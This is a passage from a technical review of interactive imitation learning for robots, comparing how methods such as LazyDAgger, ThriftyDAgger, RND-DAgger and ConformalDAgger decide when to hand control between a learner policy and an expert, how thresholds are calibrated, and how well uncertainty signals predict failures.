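The thermostat compares the same temperature with both thresholds, but LazyDAgger compares the classifier's output with 0.5 for a handover and the measured discrepancy with β_R for a return. It uses the handover threshold β_H only to label the classifier's training data. Setting β_R below β_H therefore creates a true hysteresis band only if the classifier is always right. In that case, the discrepancy must be at least β_H for a handover and must then fall to β_R before the learner regains control.

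Suppose the classifier is wrong, so that the ten scores in the table are values of f but the learner's proposals are very close to the expert's throughout. At step 2, f is 0.53, so the expert acts. The measured discrepancy is below β_R, so control returns to the learner immediately. At step 3, f is 0.49 and the learner acts, and at step 4, f is 0.52 and the expert acts again. Control switches six times and the expert acts for three steps, the same as with a single threshold. Lowering β_R would help only if it were below the measured discrepancy, which is tiny.

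The opposite mismatch can keep the expert in control for too long. If the learner's method is sound but differs from the expert's, the discrepancy may stay above β_R long after the classifier would have classified the state as safe.

One remedy is to use the measured discrepancy to decide both when to hand control to the expert and when to return it to the learner. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) tests a version of LazyDAgger that does this, which gives it a true hysteresis band. But, like EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy rule, this version needs an action from the expert at every step, so it loses the main advantage of robot gating.

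ThriftyDAgger has a true hysteresis band on only one of its two signals, the risk estimate. For novelty, Hoque and colleagues use ensemble disagreement to decide when to hand control to the expert, and the measured discrepancy between the learner's proposals and the expert's actions to decide when to return it. They regard discrepancy as a more precise indication of novelty once the expert is acting, but using a different score for the return can cause rapid switching. Suppose the disagreement threshold is 0.05 and disagreement over four steps is 0.052, 0.048, 0.053 and 0.047. If the risk stays low and the learner's proposals match the expert's actions, the expert acts on the first and third steps and the learner on the second and fourth.

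To prevent this, every score that can trigger a handover needs its own lower return threshold, and control should return to the learner only when all the scores are below their return thresholds. Extra conditions on the return, such as a small measured discrepancy, can only prolong an intervention, so they don't cause more rapid switching. Adding a handover trigger without its own return threshold does weaken the protection against it.

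### A band on ensemble disagreement itself

Ensemble disagreement suits a true band because the system can compute it at every step, no matter who is in control, without needing the expert's action. Let V be the disagreement, and suppose the handover threshold is 0.05 and the return threshold is 0.025. In the earlier example, the steering commands proposed by the five ensemble members have a variance of V = 0.116, so the expert takes over. As the expert steers back towards familiar road, V falls to 0.04. With a single threshold of 0.05, the learner would regain control at this point, but with the band, the expert stays in control until V falls below 0.025.

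Because V is a variance, halving it reduces the standard deviation of the members' proposals by only 29%, from 0.224 to 0.158. A designer who wants the standard deviation to halve before control returns has to set the return threshold to a quarter of the handover threshold.

A band on V alone ignores what the expert is doing. If all the members agree on a wrong action, V is low and control returns, even though the expert is plainly acting differently. A better rule would require both low disagreement and a small measured discrepancy:

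- Hand over if V > 0.05.
- Return if V < 0.025 and ‖a − a*‖² < δᵣ.

This still limits how often control switches, because V has to cross the whole band between switches. It also uses the better information available during an intervention. The drawback is that either condition can delay the return to the learner. If the expert is working with an unfamiliar object, V may stay high until the run ends, because the ensemble does not learn from the intervention until it trains again.

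### Requiring several readings in a row

A rule can also prevent rapid switching by imposing a waiting period instead of a second threshold. *Relay Control* describes a "deadtime", a period after each switch during which the heater may not switch again. Biré and colleagues use a related rule in RND-DAgger, where the expert takes over as soon as the score exceeds a threshold, but the learner regains control only after the score has been at or below that same threshold for W consecutive steps. A single score above the threshold restarts the count.

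In the ten-step example, let the threshold be 0.5 and W = 2, and let control return to the learner at the second low reading in a row. The expert takes over at step 2. The low readings at steps 3 and 5 are each followed by a high one, so the expert keeps control. Steps 7 and 8 are both low, so the learner acts from step 8. This gives two switches and six expert steps, the same as with the band from 0.3 to 0.5.

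The two rules can differ on other sequences. If the score drops straight to 0.1 after a handover and stays there, the band returns control to the learner at once, whereas a persistence rule with W = 30 keeps the expert in control for almost 30 more steps. If the score instead settles at 0.49, the band keeps the expert in control, but the persistence rule eventually returns control to the learner and the next small rise triggers another handover. A band doesn't prevent rapid switching when the score jumps across the whole band in a single step, while a persistence rule limits switching however far the score jumps.

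RND-DAgger's score comes from random network distillation. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs in the states in the dataset. The second network becomes accurate only in states like those, so the squared difference between the two outputs measures how unfamiliar a state is. Neither this score nor ensemble disagreement needs the expert's action, but ensemble disagreement depends on what the learner proposes to do and this score doesn't. Biré and colleagues argue that not depending on the learner's proposed action makes the score more robust with human experts, who may act differently in the same state on different occasions.

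Anyone implementing the method should follow the description in the text, not the printed pseudocode. The pseudocode resets the count to zero whenever the learner acts and calls the expert whenever the count is below W, so taken literally, it would call the expert back after every learner action. The count should matter only while the expert is in control.

### What persistence did to the number of handovers

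Biré and colleagues tested the methods on a car-racing game (RaceCar), the simulated runner HalfCheetah and a maze-navigation game, using programs as the experts. They also added the persistence rule to EnsembleDAgger and to the version of LazyDAgger that uses measured discrepancy throughout. The table shows how many times the expert took control during training, averaged over eight training runs. They call these context switches but count only handovers to the expert, so the number of switches in both directions is about twice as high.

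| Method | RaceCar | HalfCheetah | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger | 3,437 | 312 | 1,238 |
| LazyDAgger with persistence | 759 | 78 | 876 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,785 | 1,452 | 2,871 |
| EnsembleDAgger with persistence | 77 | 315 | 2,034 |
| RND-DAgger without persistence | not reported | 1,985 | not reported |
| RND-DAgger | 368 | 708 | 1,214 |

In HalfCheetah, the persistence rule cut RND-DAgger's handovers by 64%, from 1,985 to 708. The learner's final score was 2,490 with the rule and 2,432 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Without the rule, RND-DAgger called the expert more often than either of the older methods, so its low counts depend heavily on the rule and not only on its measure of unfamiliarity.

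The persistence rule also reduced handovers for both older methods in every task, though by only 29% in the maze. In RaceCar, LazyDAgger with a band but no persistence rule had more handovers than EnsembleDAgger, which had neither. This is possibly because the car has only four discrete actions, so the discrepancy may jump across the band whenever the learner and the expert choose differently. Biré and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best final performance, not the fewest handovers, so other settings might produce less switching.

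The best value of W was 30 in RaceCar and 5 in the other two tasks. Biré and colleagues assume ten actions per second for the games, so these values correspond to three seconds of uninterrupted low scores in RaceCar and half a second in the maze.

### When the expert never gets to stop

The lowest handover counts in the table are misleading because the expert did nearly all the work in those runs. In HalfCheetah, LazyDAgger with persistence had 78 handovers because the expert took control once in each episode and never gave it back. EnsembleDAgger with persistence behaved much the same way in RaceCar.

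Biré and colleagues blame the LazyDAgger result on the combination of a band with a persistence rule. To see how the two can compound, suppose each reading during an intervention is below the handover threshold with probability 0.9, and below the lower return threshold with probability 0.5, independently of the other readings. The table gives the average number of readings before control returns.

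| | One reading needed | Five in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Lower return threshold | 2 | 62 |

Either measure alone adds a few steps, but using both can keep the expert in control for most of an episode. Real scores are not independent from step to step, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't predict its size.

Compounding is a plausible but uncertain explanation for the HalfCheetah results, because the published settings don't fit them. The settings list a handover threshold of zero for LazyDAgger in that task, and the return threshold is a fraction of it, so both are zero. The expert should then have stayed in control even without the persistence rule, but the version without that rule had 312 handovers.

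A system can also wait for several high readings before it hands control to the expert, but this leaves the learner in control of a robot that may be about to fail. Waiting for several low readings before returning control takes more of the expert's time instead. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), which describes switching based on ensemble variance for chemistry robots, uses the variance over a window of recent steps. A longer window delayed detection and increased false alarms, while a shorter one was more likely to miss brief but critical periods of uncertainty. *SAFE-CHEM* also requires more than two components of the action to be uncertain before it switches, because some actions, such as grasping, are uncertain even when they go well.

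## How the thresholds are chosen, and whether they stay valid as the learner improves

The examples so far have used handover thresholds such as 0.05 with no explanation of how they were chosen. If a threshold is too low, the expert is called constantly, and if it is too high, the learner fails without getting help. A threshold that works at the start of training may also stop working later, because retraining changes the scores.

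### Tuning by hand

As a rule of thumb, SafeDAgger's threshold should mark about 20% of the initial data as unsafe. The designer calculates the learner's action discrepancy in every state of that data and sets the threshold so that a fifth of the discrepancies exceed it. If ten states have discrepancies of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.005, 0.007, 0.012 and 0.030, any threshold between 0.007 and 0.012 marks two of them as unsafe. The threshold depends on the task, and Zhang and Cho used 0.0025 for steering, while Hoque and colleagues used 0.008 when they ran SafeDAgger on peg insertion.

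The 20% figure is not based on any measure of danger, but it is used only once, to set the threshold. The threshold then stays fixed, so fewer states exceed it as the learner comes closer to the expert. Zhang and Cho found that the expert's share of the driving shrank over the rounds even with a fixed threshold. In theory, they could have preserved much of DAgger's guarantee by gradually raising the threshold until the learner was always in control, but they did not need to in their experiments.

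LazyDAgger has two thresholds, and Hoque and colleagues start both at the 20% value. They first raise the handover threshold to make handovers rarer, while still giving the learner enough supervision to perform well. They then lower the return threshold, starting from the same value as the handover threshold, to lengthen interventions without adding too many expert actions. On peg insertion, they ended with a handover threshold of 0.015 and a return threshold a quarter as large.

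Every new setting requires a new training run, which Hoque and colleagues concede places an unnecessary burden on the expert. They tried nine settings on each of three simulated robots, using programs as the experts. One LazyDAgger run on peg insertion took 82 interventions and 996 human actions, so in nine such runs a person would have to make over 700 interventions and almost 9,000 actions to choose two numbers. A coarse search may be enough, since the simulated results changed little except at extreme settings.

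### ThriftyDAgger's budget

ThriftyDAgger replaces the search with one number that the expert can choose directly. This is the budget αₕ, the share of time steps at which the system should request an intervention. The system then calculates all four thresholds from data:

- δₕ, the handover threshold for disagreement, is the (1 − αₕ) quantile of V(s) over all the states the learner has visited.
- βₕ, the handover threshold for risk, is the (1 − αₕ) quantile of Risk(s, a) over the same states, where a is the learner's action.
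- δᵣ, the return threshold for discrepancy, is the mean of ‖a − a*‖² over the states in which the expert has acted, calculated after the learner has trained.
- βᵣ, the return threshold for risk, is the median of Risk(s, a) over the states the learner has visited.

A share αₕ of the scores exceed the (1 − αₕ) quantile. With a budget of 1% and 5,000 visited states, δₕ lies just below the 50 highest disagreement scores. Because βᵣ is a median, the expert keeps control until the risk is lower than in half of the learner's past states. A higher quantile would shorten interventions.

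Either handover threshold alone can use up the whole budget. On peg insertion with a budget of 1%, Hoque and colleagues measured a switching rate of 1.15% from novelty and 0.79% from risk. If the two signals never coincided, the total would be 1.94%, nearly twice the budget. The actual total was probably lower, because both signals can exceed their thresholds in the same state. There were 84 interventions in 5,847 learner steps, or 1.4%. Giving each signal half of the budget would keep the combined rate within it, at least on the past states used to set the thresholds.

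The budget also limits only how often the system calls the expert, not how long the expert works each time. In the same run, the expert took 42% of the steps on a budget of 1%. Hoque and colleagues justify this by arguing that when each switch takes long enough, the number of interventions largely determines the burden. These interventions averaged 49 actions each, so the two switches in an intervention would together have to take longer than 49 actions for switching to make up most of the burden.

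### Requests from a learner that no longer needs help

A fixed threshold produces fewer requests as disagreement falls, but a threshold set at a quantile of the scores falls with them. If retraining divides the disagreement V in every state by ten, the threshold δₕ also becomes δₕ/10, and V/10 exceeds δₕ/10 in the same states where V used to exceed δₕ. The system therefore makes the same requests as before, even though the learner may be much better. At a budget of 1%, a flawless learner that finishes the task in 100 steps would still cause about one request per run for each signal.

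The rate can drop below the budget for a while if the visited states include many from a time when the learner was worse. Otherwise, it falls only if somebody lowers the budget. Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget at night, when fewer people are available, and after training, when the learner is usually better.

A relative threshold is equally unhelpful for a very poor learner. If the learner is wrong in 30% of states, a budget of 1% leaves it in control in most of those states.

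### Why retraining shifts the scores

Retraining changes how much the ensemble's members disagree, but their errors do not necessarily change in the same way. Disagreement can fall because the members now act correctly or because they all make the same mistake. A disagreement of 0.05 may therefore correspond to frequent failures before an update and rare ones after it, or the reverse.

SafeDAgger's threshold is less likely to become invalid as the learner improves. The threshold is a distance between two actions, so its meaning stays the same after every update, and the classifier retrains along with the learner. Reward-DAgger can keep its threshold fixed because its estimate of progress does not depend on the learner.

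Recomputing a quantile of disagreement takes no expert time, since the system only runs the new ensemble on stored states. Updating the risk scores takes more work, because the risk network needs new runs in which the learner acts alone. ThriftyDAgger's printed algorithm recomputes the thresholds after each episode but just before it retrains the learner, so the next episode uses thresholds fitted to the previous version of the learner.

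Recomputing the quantile restores the intended rate of requests, but it doesn't show whether high scores are still associated with failure. Checking this requires someone to judge what the learner was about to do.

### Tracking a target for detected errors

*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) criticises ThriftyDAgger because its rate of requests does not depend on how well the learner performs. In ASkDAgger, when the learner asks for help, it also shows the expert its plan, such as where it would pick up an object and put it down. The expert accepts the plan, or rejects it and supplies a better one. Each answer shows whether the learner was right at the level of uncertainty it had when it asked.

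The designer chooses a target for one of three quantities: the share of wrong plans that lead to a request (sensitivity), the share of sound plans that the robot carries out without asking (specificity), or the success rate of the robot and expert together. For a sensitivity target, the system sets its threshold as follows:

1. It takes the most recent decisions, going back far enough to include a minimum number of rejected plans (15 in the robot experiments).
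2. It fits a straight line to the uncertainty scores over successive updates and uses it to adjust the old scores. If uncertainty has been falling by 0.01 per update, a score of 0.40 from ten updates ago counts as 0.30.
3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that gives the probability of a wrong plan at each level of uncertainty.
4. For plans the expert never saw, it draws a label of right or wrong at random, with the probability that the curve gives.
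5. It finds the threshold that meets the target on all these labels. It repeats the last two steps several times and uses the median threshold.

If the system asked only about plans above the threshold, it would learn nothing about plans below the threshold, so it also asks at random, with a probability of 10% or 20% in the experiments. These random requests also catch some wrong plans. If the threshold catches a share σ of the wrong plans and the probability of a random request is p, together they catch a share σ + p(1 − σ). For a target of 90% with p = 0.2, the threshold itself has to catch only 87.5%.

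The random requests continue however good the learner becomes, so at p = 0.2 even a flawless learner would consult the expert on one plan in five. Up-to-date labels also become harder to get as the learner's errors become rarer. If the learner is wrong in 2% of decisions and the system catches 90% of those errors, collecting 15 rejected plans takes about 830 decisions, and many of those plans will come from older versions of the learner.

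In handwritten digit recognition, the method tracked targets from 10% to 90% for all three quantities. When the target was for overall success, requests fell to a minimum once the learner exceeded it unaided. On robots, Luijkx and colleagues tested only the sensitivity target, using simulated pick-and-place tasks and a real arm that put bolts into a model engine. The method stayed close to the target, but they do not prove that it always will. The method relies on the logistic curve and the straight line being good approximations. It also suits only robots that make a few large decisions, because a person cannot approve motor commands ten times a second.

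### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction methods put an interval around a model's prediction and adjust its width so that it contains the right answer a chosen share of the time. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the learner's proposed action, with the expert's action as the right answer. Its method, ConformalDAgger, calls the expert when the interval becomes too wide.

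Let q be the distance from the learner's action to one end of the interval. Whenever the system sees the expert's action, it updates q to

q + (γ/p)(e − m)

Here e is 1 if the expert's action was beyond that end of the interval and 0 otherwise, m is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of observing the expert's action at that step. q changes only at steps where the action is observed. With m = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, a miss increases q by 0.045 and a hit reduces it by 0.005, so q holds steady when one action in ten is a miss.

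For a constant γ and p, the guarantee is that the average miss rate over T steps differs from m by at most

S/(γT) + 1/(pT)

where S is the largest possible error. This needs no assumption about how the states or the expert's actions arise, so it holds even if the expert changes strategy. Strictly, it must refer to an average over the random pattern of feedback, because q can't adjust in a run where the expert happens never to act. It is also a long-run guarantee. With S = 1 and the values above, the limit is 0.53 after 200 steps, which is too loose to be useful. An episode in the simulation lasts at most 200 steps, and the intervals then reset. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots work over short runs, and they rely on experiments to show that the method is useful there.

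The system also needs the value of p. In the experiments p was known, because the expert supplied an action a random 20% of the time in addition to answering requests. Real supervisors step in mostly when the robot is going wrong, so assuming a constant p would give misses too much weight and make the intervals too wide.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only how often the interval contains the expert's action. It doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help or fails. Zhao and colleagues still hand-picked the interval width that triggers a request, so that the robot would make few requests in the first episodes. They settled on 0.06 in simulation. At 0.03, the robot asked for help 70–80% of the time from the first episode.

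ConformalDAgger is most useful when the expert's goal changes during training. In one simulation, a robot arm had learned to carry a cup to one place when the expert began to prefer another. The expert's share of control immediately rose from about 20% to about 60% under ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% under EnsembleDAgger. An ensemble trained on the old goal can still agree about where to take the cup, so no threshold on its disagreement can detect the change. When the expert's goal stayed the same, the two methods performed similarly.

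### A percentile from the training data

*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold without consulting an expert. Its policies generate actions from random noise, so one policy can produce two different actions in the same situation. The system measures the distance between two such actions. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this distance on the training data, and the system intervenes when the distance exceeds it at two consecutive decisions.

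Five training trajectories gave much the same distribution of scores as 100 trajectories or the full training set, which suggests that calibration can be done with very little data. But the match was clearest among the low scores, and the 95th percentile depends on the high ones.

Chen and colleagues also compared percentiles on 10,030 simulated tests with altered conditions. The policy succeeded in 80.2% of them without interventions. With interventions, it succeeded in 83.1% with the threshold at the 85th percentile, 83.9% at the 90th, 84.6% at the 95th and 83.6% at the 99th. The choice of percentile made little difference overall but mattered for particular disturbances. Raising the threshold from the 85th to the 99th percentile reduced success from 84.2% to 76.2% when the robot started in an unusual position, but increased it from 79.5% to 89.6% when the sensors were noisy.

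This quantile comes from the training data, not from the states the robot visits, so it does not fix the rate of interventions. With the same threshold, corrective actions made up 0.04% of all actions when only the wording of the instructions changed, and 12.59% when the robot started in an unusual position.

These interventions are automatic. The system takes one action that moves the robot towards a similar state from a recorded demonstration, and then the policy resumes. A false alarm wastes about 84 milliseconds of computation and one movement. In a system that calls a human expert, a false alarm would interrupt that person's work, so the threshold would probably need to be set at a higher percentile.

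Chen and colleagues also kept the policy frozen, so their threshold could not go out of date. A learner that keeps training could recompute the percentile after each update, but an ensemble's training data could give too low a threshold. The members agree in states they have trained on, so the 95th percentile of their disagreement there may be close to zero, and their disagreement in almost any new state would exceed it. Demonstrations held back from training would give a more realistic threshold but leave the learner fewer examples to imitate.

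## Does disagreement find the states where a policy fails?

A threshold sets how often the robot calls the expert, but the calls are useful only if the score is high when the learner is about to fail. Ensemble disagreement measures, at best, how unfamiliar a state is, not how likely the learner is to fail there. The case for using it assumes that learners mostly fail in unfamiliar states. Critics object that a learner can fail in familiar states and succeed in new ones, and that a system should therefore look directly for signs of failure, such as lost progress.

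Earlier experiments do not settle the dispute. Menda and colleagues found disagreement a better guide than action discrepancy, and in the ThriftyDAgger ablation, switching control based on disagreement prevented most failures on peg insertion without the risk estimate. But neither experiment measured how often disagreement rose before a failure, or how often it rose in a run that was going well.

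### Missed failures and false alarms

Disagreement does not reveal a failure when the ensemble's members make the same mistake. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, for instance, the models' errors grew on the slippery floor while their disagreement shrank.

Disagreement causes a false alarm when several actions are good and ensemble members choose different ones, such as passing a box on the left or on the right. Harmless novelty also causes false alarms. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) therefore uses two stages. The first flags anything unlike the demonstrations, and the second uses a vision-language model to discard harmless differences, such as a change in the background.

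False alarms matter more as the learner improves. Suppose a trigger catches 90% of failures and wrongly interrupts 10% of successful runs, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.9. If the learner fails in half of its runs, 90% of the calls to the expert are useful. If it fails in only 5%, 1,000 runs produce 45 useful calls and 95 needless ones.

### Ensemble variance in a chemistry laboratory

*SAFE-CHEM* comes closest to a direct test. Its ensembles contained up to 15 recurrent networks, each trained on a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations that a program had generated from ten human ones. In simulation, a robot arm had to lift a piece of glassware, move a piece between two instruments, or insert a vial into a rack. The researchers first let the ensemble run without a backup and sorted the runs into successes and failures. The variance of the proposed actions was clearly lower in the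 successful runs.

They used those runs to set a variance limit for each of the robot's seven action components. With the limit at the 0.90 quantile, one reading in ten exceeds it even in successful runs. They therefore counted the high readings in a sliding window of about ten steps and flagged a component only when the count reached a set number. The system signaled a failure when more than two components were flagged at once.

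The table shows how the required count affected the F1 score, which combines the share of failures a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| High readings required | Lift | Pick and place | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

If half the runs failed, a detector that flagged every run would score 0.67. A single high reading therefore seems useless as a warning, while sustained high variance is a good one. Under the same assumption, a score of 0.90 could mean catching 90% of failures and interrupting 10% of successful runs, or catching every failure and interrupting 22% of successful runs. The researchers chose a count of eight because it scored best on these runs, so new runs would probably give lower scores.

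In the insertion task, the ensemble's variance peaked near the end, as the robot lined up the vial with the rack. This is the kind of bottleneck where Hoque and colleagues feared disagreement would be low. But the variance sometimes stayed below the limit when a vial sat badly in the rack, so the ensemble missed the failure, and the backup could not always repair it afterwards.

With ten networks, switching to the backup raised success from 69.0% to 97.0% on pick and place (0.95 quantile) and from 55.0% to 67.3% on insertion (0.90 quantile). These gains are weak evidence that variance triggered the switch at the right moments, because the backup was a dependable rule-based controller that could improve results even when the switch was unnecessary. The experiment did not compare variance with another trigger or with random switching. Unnecessary switches could also do harm, and the backup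 knocked the object over after some badly timed handovers during lifting.

### Disagreement against a measure of progress

Li and colleagues compared triggers, but did not test disagreement by itself. Their simulated tests used four tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of household manipulation. The learner ran each task 200 times. Fifty of those runs were used to train the detectors that need training, and the other 150 were used to test all the detectors. Reward-DAgger, which detects lost progress, had the highest balanced accuracy on every task, at least 0.96.

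It also triggered fairly early. At settings with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.90, the average trigger time in failed runs was between 22% and 35% of the maximum run length, or 9 to 14 seconds into a 40-second run. Li and colleagues measured from the start of the run because it is hard to label exactly when a failure starts. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the robot had already been failing for several seconds by the time it triggered.

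ThriftyDAgger, one of the methods compared, calls the expert when either novelty, measured by ensemble disagreement, or estimated risk is high. A poor risk estimate could cause many false alarms even if disagreement worked well. ThriftyDAgger's worse result is therefore evidence against combining the two signals this way, but only weak evidence against disagreement.

Another rival method, *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024), was designed for diffusion policies and needs only one policy. A diffusion policy learns by removing noise from demonstrated actions. Diff-DAgger adds noise to the action the policy proposes, has the policy remove it, and uses the error, called the denoising loss, as its score. A large loss suggests that the combination of situation and action is unlike the training data.

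The table shows how often a real robot arm succeeded without human help, before training and after two rounds of human corrections. Each method collected the same number of expert actions per round, and each figure comes from 20 runs.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Marker into cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
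| Bread into bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Across the four tasks combined, the learners succeeded in 51 of 80 runs with Reward-DAgger, 42 with ThriftyDAgger and 44 with Diff-DAgger, compared with 39 before training. Reward-DAgger's lead is encouraging but could be due to chance.

### When a clock looks like a failure detector

High balanced accuracy can also have a trivial cause. Many experiments stop a run as soon as it succeeds but let a failing run continue to the time limit. If every success ends by step 20 and every failure lasts 48 steps, an alarm that always sounds at step 24 separates them perfectly without using any data from the robot.

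Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, worked out how well such a clock can do. Let D be the largest gap, at any one step, between the share of successful runs that have ended and the share of failed runs that have ended. The clock's balanced accuracy can then reach

(1 + D)/2

For example, if 90% of successes and 10% of failures have ended by step 24, D is at least 0.8 and the clock can score at least 0.9.

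They compared this clock with published monitors, including FIPER, which combines the novelty of the camera images with the spread of the actions a policy generates. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.712 and the clock's was 0.971. In 816 new runs of another policy, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965. A clock could reach an accuracy of at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 published sets of runs they examined.

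A fairer comparison includes only runs still going at a given step, where elapsed time alone scores exactly 0.5. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER scored 0.533 on the pushing task, no better than chance, and between 0.547 and 0.669 on three other tasks.

The audit did not cover Reward-DAgger or SAFE-CHEM, but the same problem may affect both. Reward-DAgger's successful runs apparently ended at success, and its check for stalled progress needs 225 readings before it can trigger. In SAFE-CHEM, most failed lifts were timeouts, so the variance had more chances to exceed its limit in failed runs. A robot may use elapsed time, since a run that has taken far longer than usual probably needs help, but a designer should know whether adding an ensemble improves on a timer alone.

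### Measuring disagreement in very large policies

SAFE-CHEM trained 15 networks, which was feasible because they were small. Vision-language-action models have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, so training even a second one takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained model on the same data in different random orders.

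Their policies generate actions by flow matching. The policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action in ten small steps, and at each step the network outputs a velocity, the direction and speed of the next change. Römer and colleagues run one policy through these steps, give both networks the same half-formed action at each of them, and average

s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two velocities, and s rises from 0 for pure noise towards 1 for the finished action. The weight is 1 at s = 0.5 and 9 at s = 0.9, so differences near the end count most. The calculation is then repeated along the other policy's path.

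Comparing velocities rather than finished actions reduces one kind of false alarm. Two identical policies could generate different finished actions, one passing a box on the left and the other on the right, but their velocities would always match, so the score would be zero.

Römer and colleagues tested the velocity score in simulation and on a real arm, often in altered scenes. Its balanced accuracy averaged 72%, 8 percentage points above the best alternative, a detector of unusual camera images. The velocity score did better because it raised fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for the image detector. If these averages cover the same tests, the velocity score caught about 63% of failures and the image detector about 70%. A stricter threshold would reduce the image detector's false alarms but also its detections, so the result doesn't establish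 which signal would catch more failures at the same false-alarm rate.

On the real arm, an ensemble of four policies reached 78%, compared with 73% for two, but added 251 milliseconds to each action calculation instead of 89. Adding random noise to one policy's weights, which avoids training a second policy, gave 68% with a version of the calculation that takes less compute.

### Why samples from one policy are different

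Generating several actions from a single policy and measuring their spread takes even less compute, but the spread partly reflects how varied the demonstrations were. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) states that sampling summarises the overall diversity of possible actions.

In the earlier example, the expert steers round a box at −0.5 half the time and +0.5 the other half. A policy that has learned this perfectly generates actions with a variance of 0.25, however many demonstrations it learned from, so the robot would call the expert at every box. The robot may also fail to call the expert when it needs help, because in an unfamiliar state a policy may produce nearly the same wrong action every time. Samples from one policy cannot show that another policy, trained equally well on the same data, would act differently.

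### Looking inside the policy

A trained policy's internal features may also show that a situation is unusual. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors the features that the vision-language part of a model passes to the part that generates actions. It finds the main directions in which these features vary across the demonstrations, then scores a new scene by how far its features differ from the average outside those directions. For example, if there were three features and only the first two varied in the demonstrations, a scene that differed from the average by 4, −1 and 0.3 would score 0.3, because only the third difference is in a feature that didn't vary before.

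The system also adjusts its threshold after each intervention. It lowers the threshold if the expert began by undoing the robot's last movement, so that it calls the expert earlier next time, and raises it if the learner would have acted much as the expert did.

Zhao and colleagues tested 15 combinations of a simulated task and a policy. Their score separated failed from successful runs better than Diff-DAgger's denoising loss in all 13 combinations where they tested both. But each policy had trained on a narrow range of conditions, and the test runs combined those conditions with altered ones designed to expose its weaknesses. A score that only recognised the altered conditions would also do well, so the results don't show whether their score detects failure or just unfamiliar conditions.

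They also found that detecting failures well isn't enough to train the learner well. In one task, they had the expert take over at a fixed step and kept the number of expert actions used for training the same whichever step they chose. The trained learner succeeded in 42% of runs when the expert had taken over at the start, and in 78% when the takeover was at step 80. After an early handover, much of the expert's effort goes into demonstrating what the learner can already do, even if the run would have failed without help.

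Internal features also detect failures much better on some tasks than on others. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) measured how far a policy's internal state was from those in successful runs or demonstrations. With runs of each task cut to a common length, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.98 for one group of LIBERO tasks and 0.56 for another. AUROC is the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Lyu, Chen and Beksi acknowledge that the method may miss failures whose internal states resemble the demonstrations, which is also the main weakness of disagreement.

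### Comparing the signals on the same policies

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these approaches on ten LIBERO tasks, using a small vision-language-action model: disagreement between two policies, samples from one policy, and internal features. The internal-feature method measures how poorly the training demonstrations cover the features of a new scene. It has two versions, one using features from the vision-language part of the model and the other using features from the part that generates actions.

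Every method scored the starting scene before the robot moved. Keller and colleagues first checked whether tasks with higher scores had higher failure rates. They then handed the highest-scoring scenes to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human expert, and measured the gain in success. They scaled this gain so that 0 matches choosing scenes at random and 1 matches choosing them in hindsight.

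| Signal | Correlation with failure across tasks | Gain, all scenes ranked together | Gain, scenes ranked within each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies: velocities | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Two policies: finished actions | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| One policy: spread of samples | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Internal features: vision-language part | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Internal features: action part | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
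| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0 |

Internal features did about as well as velocity disagreement and needed only one policy. Comparing finished actions did worse than comparing velocities, which fits the concern that ensemble members may choose different good actions. The spread of samples did even worse.

Yet counting the demonstrations of each task did at least as well as any of these signals in the first two columns. At the first checkpoint, the policy had been trained on demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks and almost always failed the other seven. The signals seem to have succeeded largely because they separated new tasks from familiar ones. This also explains why the spread of samples did as well as it did. Its rank correlation with the lack of demonstrations was 0.64 at that checkpoint. After training had added some demonstrations of every task, that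 correlation fell to 0.21, while the correlation for velocity disagreement was still 0.82.

A handover rule has to predict whether a particular run will fail, usually within a single task, which is harder. Within a task, all the signals were weak, with an AUROC for failure of 0.55 for velocity disagreement and 0.61 for the better of the internal-feature scores. Chance limits any score calculated before a run starts, because runs from the same starting scene can end differently. After ten rounds of training, these differences accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes.

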